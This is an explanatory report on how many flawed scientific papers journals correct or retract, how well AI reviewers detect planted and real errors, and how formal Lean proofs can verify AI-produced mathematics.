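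The number of corrections is a poor measure of how many serious errors journals fix, since most corrections may concern trivial ones. *PLOS ONE* once announced that it would correct about 1,000 papers within a few months. Retraction Watch's *PLOS ONE to correct 1,000 papers, add author proof step* reports that the errors were in details such as authors' names, affiliations and funding statements, and had accumulated over two years in which the journal gave minor corrections low priority.

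### Searching papers for flaws

Some flaws can be seen in the published paper, such as a picture of proteins, cells or tissue that appears twice as if it came from different experiments. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang looked for such duplicates in 20,621 papers from 40 journals. Bik examined the images by eye, and her two colleagues checked what she flagged. All three agreed that 782 of the papers, or 3.8%, contained duplicates.

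Some of these duplications could have happened because someone pasted in the wrong file. In others the copy had been shifted, rotated or retouched, and Bik and colleagues thought at least half of the papers with duplicated images showed signs of deliberate manipulation. The share of papers with duplicated images ranged from 0.3% in a journal that screened images before publication to 12.4% in another. The method misses pictures reused from a different paper, invented pictures that appear only once, and false numbers in graphs and tables. It also cannot show whether a duplicated image changes the conclusion.

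Statistics can be checked in a similar way, because a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which reflect the sample size, determine the p-value. A t-statistic of 1.90 with 118 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.06, so a printed value of 0.04 is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues (2016), in *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology*, used a program called statcheck to recalculate more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Of the papers with results that statcheck could read, half contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an inconsistency that could change whether a result counted as significant.

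Statcheck cannot identify which of the printed numbers is wrong. It wrongly flags results when authors use a one-sided test, which halves the p-value, or adjust for several tests without saying so in the usual format. The p-value may also belong to a result that isn't central to the paper. One in eight is therefore an estimate of the share of papers that should be rechecked.

Fabricated data usually leave no such trace in the published paper. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020, looking for signs such as copied blocks of numbers. He reported in 2021 that 14% contained false data. He found false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet with a row for every patient, and in 2% of the other 373.

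The contrast suggests that a reader without the spreadsheet will miss most fabricated trials. But part of the difference comes from selection. For much of the period, the journal asked for spreadsheets mainly when it had reasons for concern, so the 44% doesn't apply to trials in general. Carlisle also judged the trials alone, and they were all submitted to one journal, which rejected some of them.

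A broader search for errors requires reviewers who have a reason to spend days on one paper. ERROR, a project that Malte Elson and colleagues started at the University of Bern in 2024, pays reviewers to check influential papers along with their data and code, and pays them more if they find serious errors. It aims to cover 100 papers. The first reports are too few to estimate an error rate, and even 100 papers would leave a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The original authors must also agree to take part, so careless or dishonest authors can decline.

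Language models can search far more papers at much lower cost. In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 randomly chosen papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated table entries and invalid steps in proofs, and another tried to weed out false alarms. The researchers told both copies to ignore matters of judgment such as novelty.

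The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. In 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, it flagged a mistake that could affect the results or mislead a reader. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. In another, the proof of a theorem about neural networks contained a step that did not follow.

Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both figures held for all papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60). But the flags they checked came only from papers with at least one serious flag, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The people confirming the flags had also built the checker and could read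 its reasoning before judging them.

The count of serious mistakes is less certain than the total, because the checker and the human readers disagreed about the seriousness of 38 of the 263 confirmed mistakes. Few of these papers would need retracting, since an author can often repair a proof or correct a formula and keep the conclusion. Flags per paper at the NeurIPS conference rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, perhaps partly because papers began to include longer appendices, but the rise also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages.

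### How many flawed papers have been removed

If 3.8% of papers in a field have a serious image problem, and journals retract 0.2% of papers for any reason, they have removed at most about one in nineteen of the papers with image problems. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every retracted paper had a duplicated image.

This bound is rough because the two percentages come from different fields and years, and because a duplicated image does not always justify a retraction. In a later study, Bik and colleagues found duplications in 59 of 960 papers from the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology*. The journal's editors followed up every case, correcting 41 papers, retracting five and taking no action on 13. Extrapolating from these results, the researchers estimated that 35,000 papers in the literature might deserve retraction for duplicated images.

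The bound changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Papers that need removing | Papers retracted | Largest share that could have been removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (any problematic duplication) | 0.2% | One in 19 |
| 1.9% (signs of deliberate manipulation) | 0.2% | One in nine or ten |
| 0.32% (if editors would retract five of every 59) | 0.2% | About three in five |
| 3.8% | 0.41% (papers from 2022) | One in nine |
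| 3.8% | 0.03% (papers from 2010, by the trend since 1992) | About one in 127 |

The row for 2010 best matches the period Bik and colleagues searched, 1995 to 2014, when journals retracted far fewer papers than they did later. But it uses the rate for all fields, and biomedical journals retract more than average. In the row with 0.32%, journals could have removed more than half of the papers whose images justify retraction, but only if nearly all retractions were for images. In RetractBASE, manipulation of data and images together accounts for about 11% of the records. If that share applied here, journals would have removed about 7% of those papers.

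*Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a post by a scientist at the University of Regensburg, compares a retraction rate of 0.2% with the 40% to over 80% of published work that it describes as unreliable. Figures that high make sense only if "unreliable" includes findings that fail to replicate, and journals aren't expected to retract a careful study because its result was a false positive. Still, the comparison shows that the absence of a retraction notice is almost no evidence that a finding is true.

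### Paper mills

Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues (2025) estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the number of suspected paper-mill papers doubles about every 1.5 years, while the number of retracted papers doubles every 3.3 years. At those rates, suspected mill papers would grow about sixteenfold in six years, while retractions would grow about three and a half times.

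Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) describes how researchers identified suspect papers by tracing networks of people and journals. At *PLOS ONE*, 45 editors handled 1.3% of all articles but 30.2% of those the journal later retracted, and more than half of these editors had written retracted papers themselves. A broker that sold guaranteed publication kept a list of cooperating journals and added new ones as a major index dropped the old ones.

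Using data up to 2020, Richardson and colleagues calculated that journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers. They expected the share to settle at around 25%. Some of these papers may be genuine. The set also includes only papers that someone had already reported, so journals have probably removed a smaller share of all mill papers.

Journals had retracted 34.1% of papers with publicly reported image duplications. This is far more than the bound of one in nineteen, largely because that bound covers every duplication Bik's search would find, including those nobody has reported. Most flawed papers therefore stay in the literature either because no one notices the flaw or because someone reports it and the journal does not act.

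### What journals do with reports

Volunteers who check published papers for fraud and error have found flaws in possibly hundreds of thousands of them, according to a *Nature* article excerpted in *Why Retractions Data Could Be A Powerful Tool For Cleaning Up Science* (Price, 2025). Bik reported the 782 papers from her search to the journals. By her later account, editors had corrected or retracted only about a third of them after five years. *Molecular and Cellular Biology* acted on 46 of its 59 (78%), but its editors had taken part in the search.

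Ben Goldacre and colleagues ran a cleaner test with trials in five leading medical journals. They compared 67 trial reports with the outcomes the trial researchers had registered in advance, and found that 58 needed a correction letter because outcomes were missing or had been added without explanation. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters (40%), with a median delay of 99 days. Two of the five journals published none. Readers who come across a published letter learn about the problem, but the paper itself is unchanged.

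Journals do not always correct papers even when authors report the errors themselves. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist who became president of Stanford University, alerted *Cell* in 2015 to problems with images in one of his papers, and the editors decided no action was needed. In 2016 he and the editors of *Science* agreed on corrections to two other papers. STAT reports that *Science* never posted the corrections, by mistake, and no longer had the emails that might have explained why. The journal retracted both papers in 2023, after a public investigation.

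Disputes about method can take as long to resolve. Researchers writing in The Jakarta Post say they asked a journal to retract a 2025 paper that, in their view, had mistaken the replanting of oil palms for a loss of farmland. The journal declined and invited a rebuttal, which was still under review nearly a year later. They also describe finding sampling errors in a 2023 *Nature* paper on deforestation for rubber. Their correction appeared after almost two years, by which time other papers had cited the original 98 times. This is one side's account, and editors may need time to work out which group of specialists is right.

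Journals can retract papers quickly when enough people scrutinize them. In 2020 *The Lancet* retracted a study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 within two weeks of publishing it, after many researchers questioned where the data had come from. By then the study had interrupted trials of the drug.

In the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, an expert committee recommends that journals assess a concern within 4 weeks, publish at least an interim notice or be close to a decision within 12 weeks, and resolve most cases within 25 weeks. It also wants editors to judge whether a paper is reliable without waiting for a university to decide whether anyone committed misconduct. This would remove one of the main causes of delay, since an editor can tell that an altered image is unreliable without knowing who altered it. Lisa Rasmussen, a bioethicist quoted by UA.News, thought the deadlines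 were reasonable under the best conditions but pointed out that editors are already overloaded.

### What a retraction achieves

Retraction reduces a paper's influence much more than a failed replication does. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012) estimated that yearly citations to biomedical papers fell by about 65% after retraction, allowing for the papers' age, while the largest estimated drop after failed replications in psychology was 14%. But Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined more than 13,000 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction.

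Mark Hanson, an immunologist at the University of Exeter whom Bradford interviewed, doubts that retractions help much, because scientists move on from bad studies anyway. He would rather have editors attach a note of concern and tackle the pressure to publish. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher who investigates fraudulent papers, told Bradford that without flags the whole literature looks reliable. Both may be right, because a specialist who knows which laboratories to distrust can ignore an unflagged bad study, but a doctor searching for trials of an unfamiliar drug can't.

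Doctors often rely on systematic reviews, which gather the trials of a treatment and pool their results. In the VITALITY study, published in the *BMJ* in 2025, Chang Xu and colleagues searched for reviews that had included any of 1,330 retracted trials. They found 847 such reviews, recalculated 3,902 of the pooled results without the retracted trials, and compared the new results with the originals.

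| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of pooled results |
|---|---|
| The effect pointed in the opposite direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The changes tended to be larger when a review had few other trials. Xu and colleagues also traced 68 of the distorted reviews into 157 clinical guidelines, which doctors use to choose treatments. These percentages apply only to reviews that had included a retracted trial, not to reviews in general.

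A review published before a trial was retracted could not have excluded it for that reason. The review's conclusion stays wrong until someone recalculates it without the trial, even if every reader of the trial sees the retraction notice. Retracting trials sooner would prevent some of this damage. VITALITY cannot measure the effect of false trials that nobody has retracted, which may be the larger problem if Carlisle's findings hold at other journals.

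### An audit of a random sample

The existing searches each look for one kind of flaw or depend on what volunteers happen to notice. To estimate how many papers need a notice, auditors could draw 2,000 papers at random from those published in 2019 and 2020, which are old enough for most retractions to have happened. They would obtain each paper's data, code and original images, run the image and statistics checks, and rerun the main analysis. Two specialists, working separately and without knowing whether the journal had issued a notice, would then use the ethics committee's guidelines to decide whether the paper needed a correction, a retraction or neither. They would record suspected fraud separately from error.

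If 40 of the 2,000 papers deserved retraction, the rate would be 2%, with a margin of error from about 1.4% to 2.6%. The sample would contain only about four retracted papers, too few to estimate how often journals retract papers, so the auditors would take that rate from the large databases. If it were 0.2%, journals would have retracted between 8% and 14% of the papers that deserved it, assuming the retractions were justified. The auditors could then report every flaw to the journals and record how many acted within 25 weeks.

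At 40 hours a paper, the work would take 80,000 hours, or about 45 people for a year. Getting the data would be harder. SCORE's analysts found that authors had made data available for only 24% of papers, and authors with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse to share it. If auditors got the data for half of the papers and found that 2% of those deserved retraction, the share of the whole sample that deserved retraction could be anything from 1% to 51%. Funders could narrow this range by requiring their grant holders to hand over the data, but the result would then apply only to research those funders had paid for.

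## How well AI reviewers find errors

Auditing 2,000 papers by hand would take about 80,000 hours, but an AI reviewer can read a paper in minutes. An AI reviewer is a large language model, with or without tools such as web search, asked to assess a paper or list its errors. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave 15 models the manuscripts from the *BMJ* training trial. The best model found 96% of the planted errors, while the human reviewers had found about 27%. AI reviewers have missed more in other tests, and their scores depend heavily on the kind of error and their instructions.

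### The *BMJ* test repeated

Rust's team described the experiment in a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. Results of the *BMJ* trial were published in 2004, so a model's training data might have described the errors. The team therefore made a second set of manuscripts from 58 randomized trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Most of these trials appeared after the models' training had ended, and the models had no internet access to look up the originals.

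According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the old manuscripts and up to 99% in the new ones, so memory probably doesn't explain its score. *Large language models were better than people at detecting methodological errors in clinical studies*, an article by Gomenyuk (2026) in the Russian magazine *N+1*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and the weakest of the 15 models found 53%. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. The key limits how much a judge's preferences can affect the score, but a judge must still decide whether a vague remark counts as finding an error.

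The comparison with people is uneven. The *BMJ* had not told its reviewers to list every error, and some may have stopped at the first fatal one. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair because a model does not stop early. But stopping early explains only some of the human misses, because reviewers who recommended rejection had listed more errors than the others. The models could also apply current standards for clinical trials, some of which were not yet common when the *BMJ*'s reviewers read the papers. The human figure comes only from the old manuscripts, so nobody knows how reviewers would do on the new ones.

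A model told to search for methodological errors has an easier job than a reviewer asked for an ordinary report. Neither Geekweek nor Gomenyuk gives the prompt that Rust's team used. In another experiment, a longer prompt raised one model's detection rate by 40 percentage points.

The team also gave the models copies without planted errors, and the models reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases. It is unclear whether a "case" is a whole paper, which would mean that most unaltered papers drew no complaint, or one of the 14 types of error in one paper, which would mean that an unaltered paper drew two to four complaints on average. Some of these complaints were probably justified, because published trials contain errors. The most common complaint was that the results did not support the conclusions, and the models made it even about papers in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Human reviewers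 can miss this flaw, as most did in the propranolol manuscript, but whether a conclusion goes too far is also partly a matter of judgment.

Rust has said he will no longer review papers without AI. His results are a good reason to run an AI check on clinical trials, which follow strict rules that a model can compare with the text. They are weaker evidence about fields without such rules.

### Reviews that judges prefer

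King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with reviews by paid experts. The expert reviews came from rapidPeer, a service at King and Worthington's university, Harvard, that pays experts to review papers before they are submitted to a journal. It asks reviewers to read and comment on the whole paper. King and Worthington took 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers, and had Claude review the same papers. In one version, Claude received only the manuscript and the reviewers' guidelines. In the other, it had a purpose-built prompt and could search the web.

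GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, preferred the AI review overall in every pair, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time (26 of 30 judgments, if each editor judged every pair). King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

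The political scientist Musgrave objected in his newsletter that the judges had not seen the papers, so they may have rewarded the form of a review rather than its substance. He also thought the sample was too small for such a sweeping conclusion, and that a good reviewer picks out the few most important problems instead of covering every item on a list. He had Claude Opus 5.5 review the paper, and the review it produced contained similar criticisms.

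The 28 October version of the paper describes two checks that partly answer him. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the preference. They also checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after an AI review.

Neither check measures how many errors the reviews missed. Suppose the staff in the imaginary sleep trial could see each participant's assignment in advance. One reviewer writes two clear pages about the theory, the missing literature and the layout of the tables, all of it correct. Another points out in three blunt lines that staff could have manipulated the randomization. An editor who has not read the paper might well prefer the first review, but only the second would keep an unsound trial out of the journal. Measuring how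 many errors reviewers find requires a list of the errors in each paper, and nobody has one for the rapidPeer manuscripts.

The results of two earlier comparisons that King and Worthington cite also depend on what the researchers measured. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which reviews came from AI.

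### Detection and false alarms together

A year before Rust's experiment, AI reviewers looked much less capable. In November 2025, Xi, Rao, Payan and Shah released FLAWS, a benchmark of machine learning papers with planted errors that undermine an important claim. The best model found 39% of the errors. FLAWS did not measure false alarms.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The researchers took 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints posted after the models' training ended. For each preprint they prepared a clean copy and three altered ones, each with up to four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind, such as a contradiction between sections. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

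Twelve systems reviewed the copies. Three models each worked with two prompts, one a single sentence asking for a referee report and the other 978 lines of instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models, opens the cited papers and checks calculations with code. A panel of three models decided which errors each review had found. In the table, a flag is an objection to a clean copy, and it counts as false only if it was clearly wrong.

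| Reviewer and prompt | Astrophysics: errors found | Astrophysics: false flags | Machine learning: errors found | Machine learning: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61% | 9% | 64% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5, long | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 37% | 1% | 44% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long | 53% | 5% | 72% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12% | 7% | 11% | 4% |
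| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 37% | 6% | 51% | 23% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 3% | 77% | 4% |

Errors in citations were the hardest to find. A misquoted result looks normal to a reader who doesn't open the cited paper. The three models had no access to the cited papers, and in astrophysics they found at most 22% of these errors with either prompt, while Skepthical found 47%. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 and Claude found 58% with the long prompt, slightly more than Skepthical. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models did better there partly because they had already learned more of that literature.

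Access to tools helped only when the model used them. Claude Code is a version of Claude that can run programs and fetch papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it only read the paper and replied, and it found 42% of the numerical errors in astrophysics. With the long prompt, it wrote its own calculations and found 91%. But it never opened a cited astrophysics paper, although it could have.

False objections were concentrated in mathematics. Across the main systems, 30% of mathematical objections to clean astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general objections. An editor could therefore take a reported contradiction between two sections fairly seriously, but should have someone work through a reported mistake in a proof before sending it to the authors.

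With a third prompt of 471 words, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the astrophysics errors, almost as many as Skepthical, though 17% of its flags were false. The detection rates may also be slightly too high. One of the researchers checked the panel's 132 decisions for one paper and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. The sample is also small, and it includes only papers of up to 20 pages from a single day in each field.

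### What specialists thought of the objections

Planted errors test whether a reviewer notices a known problem, but most of a review concerns other things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI reviewers, which could read the supplementary files and the code.

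| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Each paper's best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| Each paper's weakest human reviewer | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, but King and Worthington found that AI made fewer incorrect claims. The results may differ because King and Worthington used a later model and papers from other subjects.

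The specialists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that CERN keeps those details internally and that nobody expects the authors to publish them. The AI reviewers also often reported something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution had not accounted for a known bias in climate models, but the methods section described the correction.

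The AI reviewers did best at laborious checks of statistics and code. One specialist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, a check the specialist rarely does because it takes so long.

Kim and colleagues also compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. The criticisms matched in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews. The AI reviewers could make at most five points and averaged about four, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine. If two reviewers make four points each and share two, 2 of 16 pairs match, or 12.5%. If they make nine points each and share two, 2 of 81 pairs match, or about 2.5%.

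Even after allowing for length, AI reviewers repeated each other's points more than human reviewers did. About 26% of a human reviewer's points also appeared in another human's review. For two AI reviews of average length, an overlap of 21% means three or four pairs of matching points, so most of one AI reviewer's points probably also appeared in the other's review.

A journal will therefore learn more from adding one AI reviewer to its human ones than from adding a second or third. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. But three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the specific criticisms that human reviewers had made, so a journal that replaced its human reviewers with AI would lose about half of their criticisms.

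AI reviewers can overlap less than this if they work differently. Among the astrophysics errors in the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, Skepthical was the best system at finding citation errors, and Claude Code with the long prompt was the best at finding numerical errors. For both kinds, the two systems found the same errors barely more often than chance would predict.

### Why the results range from 39% to 99%

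| Test | Planted errors | Best detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAWS, 2025 | Errors that undermine an important claim in a machine learning paper | 39% | Not measured |
| Bianchi and colleagues, 2025 | Objective mistakes in the researchers' own AI papers | 60% | 17% of the flags checked |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, 2026, astrophysics | Citations, numbers, mathematics and general errors | 71% | 3% of flags |
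| Zubeldia and colleagues, 2026, machine learning | The same four kinds | 81% | 13% of flags |
| Rust's team, 2026, old manuscripts | 14 types of error in clinical trials | 96% | Flaws reported in 14% to 29% of unaltered cases, across models |

How well AI reviewers find errors depends partly on the type of error. A model can go through a clinical trial report item by item, checking whether patients were randomly assigned to treatments and whether the conclusions match the results, but it has to follow the argument of a proof to find an invalid step.

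Newer models have probably helped too, since Rust's team tested models released well after those in FLAWS. But models available at the same time can differ just as much. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5's detection rate was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in both fields. An editor therefore can't assume that an AI reviewer will match a detection rate measured with a different model or prompt.

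The share of errors an AI reviewer finds can also depend on how many points it may raise. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from criticisms written by humans that two specialists had both rated correct, significant and well supported. GPT-5.4 made 27% of these criticisms when limited to five points and 42% when limited to 15.

Detection rates might also depend on who wrote the errors. A language model planted the errors in FLAWS and in the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues. A model might recognize such errors more easily, or less easily if they are the kind that sounds plausible to a model. One comparison suggests that the effect is small. Gemini 3.1 Pro had planted the machine learning errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had planted the astrophysics errors. With the one-sentence prompt, Gemini found 11% of its own errors and 12% of Claude's. This is only a rough test, because the two sets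 of errors were in different papers.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, whoever plants them. If someone changes 22 minutes to 32 in the abstract of the sleep trial, the table still shows 22, and a careful reader can spot the contradiction. If a mistake in the analysis had produced 32, the abstract, table and conclusion would all agree.

### AI reviews in use

Conferences and reviewers are already using AI, before better tests are available. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones at identifying technical errors. The raters had read the papers, so their ratings are better evidence than judgments based on the reviews alone. But authors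 can only rate the errors a review mentions, and they may not know which ones it missed.

Many reviewers use AI without labeling their reviews as AI-assisted. At ICLR 2026, another AI conference, a detection program classified about 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half. Scalene, a newsletter about peer review, reports that nearly 40% of reviews at the journal *Organization Science* contain some AI-generated text. These figures are estimates because detection programs make mistakes.

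If 21% of reviews come from AI, and each paper has three reviewers chosen at random, about one paper in nine will have at least two AI-generated reviews. AI reviewers tend to make the same points, so an editor who doesn't know that both reviews are AI-generated may mistake their agreement for two independent opinions. Text in a paper can also mislead AI reviewers.

Journals disagree about how reviewers may use AI. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* compares the rules at two leading finance journals. The *Journal of Finance* lets reviewers draft their reports with AI if they check the facts and take responsibility for the result. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, forbids reviewers to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, so they cannot use AI to look for errors in it.

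Authors can run the check themselves before they submit. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. In it, 35% said a Google tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments. False alarms do less harm at this stage because authors know the work and can dismiss a mistaken objection in minutes, while the same objection from a reviewer could lead to the paper's rejection.

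### Errors that nobody planted

Journals most need to know how often an AI reviewer would catch the real errors that now get into print. Some anecdotes are encouraging. Qazinform reports that Sebastian Pios, a chemist in Hangzhou, noticed that an AI model's predictions of boiling points repeatedly differed from the values in a standard reference database. He checked the original papers and found that the database was wrong. But one success doesn't show how often the model is at fault when such differences appear.

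A flag from an AI system may also be mistaken. Researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents rerun experiments from papers that ICML had accepted for oral presentation. Of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34. Some of the other papers may be wrong, but the agents may have run the experiments badly.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, came closer to the test that journals need. They used papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, so the errors were real rather than planted. But these papers were withdrawn in September 2024 or earlier, so newer models may have been trained on text about the withdrawals.

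A better test would use only errors that came to light after a model's training ended. If a fifth of the nearly 7,000 retractions a year are for honest error, about 1,400 papers a year would be candidates. Researchers would drop any paper that critics had challenged in public before training ended, and choose 200 of the rest. They would mix these with 200 papers from the same journals and months that have no notice, and give all 400 to the model without internet access. Specialists who did not know which papers had been retracted would then check every objection the model raised. With 200 known errors, the detection rate would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the other 200 papers would be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

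This would still cover only errors that somebody eventually noticed. It also could not show whether the model is better than human reviewers, because the journal's own reviewers had already missed all 200 errors. That comparison would require new reviewers who had not heard of the retractions to read the same manuscripts with the same instructions as the model.

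## How results produced by AI could be checked

An AI reviewer works from the text of a paper, so like a human reviewer, it can miss an error that looks right on the page. Some AI-generated results allow stricter checks. A program can verify a mathematical proof if the AI system writes it in a formal language, and someone else can rerun an analysis if the system saves its data and code. Other results still need a new experiment or a specialist's judgment.

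| Check | What it verifies | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step from the assumptions to the theorem | Whether the theorem says what people think it says, and whether it is new | Turning the argument into code |
| Rerunning the analysis | The published numbers follow from the data | Whether the data and the method are sound | Little, if data and code are available |
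| New experiment | The effect appears in new data | Flaws that both studies share | Often months of laboratory or field work |
| Several AI reviewers | None of them notices an error | Errors that they all miss | Minutes of computing per paper |
| Human specialists | The argument makes sense to people who know the field | Details they have no time to check | Days of skilled work |

### How a program checks a proof

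A formal proof spells out an argument in enough detail for a program to check every step. Most formal proofs written recently use Lean, a programming language made for this purpose.

The claim that the square of an even number is even has a one-line proof on paper: if n = 2k, then n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), which is twice a whole number. In Lean, the author first states the claim, using the definition of "even" from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proven theorems. A small program called the kernel confirms that each later step follows from a definition, a rule of logic or a theorem that Lean has already checked, and that the last step reaches the claim. If the author had written 2(3k²) by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof, however convincing the surrounding text was.

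Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages, and nobody formally verified it until November 2026.

AI systems sped this work up within a few months. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts were satisfied with the result. By November the same job took 30 hours. A startup called Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, and none threatened the theorem.

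The largest test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's model Claude, and it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it a day later. They used several independent checking programs in case one had a fault, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The programs worked on an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves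 the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel checks that a proof reaches its stated conclusion, but people still have to check that the conclusion is the one they wanted. In 2022 a reader noticed a typo in a problem that OpenAI had released with a Lean proof: a condition meant for the function g had been written for f. Polu (2022), replying for the team, agreed that the typo made the problem much easier, and noted that the proof was still valid for the statement as written. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from a contradiction. If a statement assumes that a number is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

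An author can also add an unproven assumption or skip a step with the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap. These shortcuts are easy to find because Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on.

Checking the statement was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a formal version of it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that version, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A theorem about newly defined objects has no existing formal version to compare against, so a specialist has to read every definition. A certificate also covers only the statement that the checkers examined. Alpöge says his proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, but the two organizations certified the original one.

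A paper can also contain errors even when the Lean proof published with it is valid. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an OpenAI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof relied on an incorrect factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

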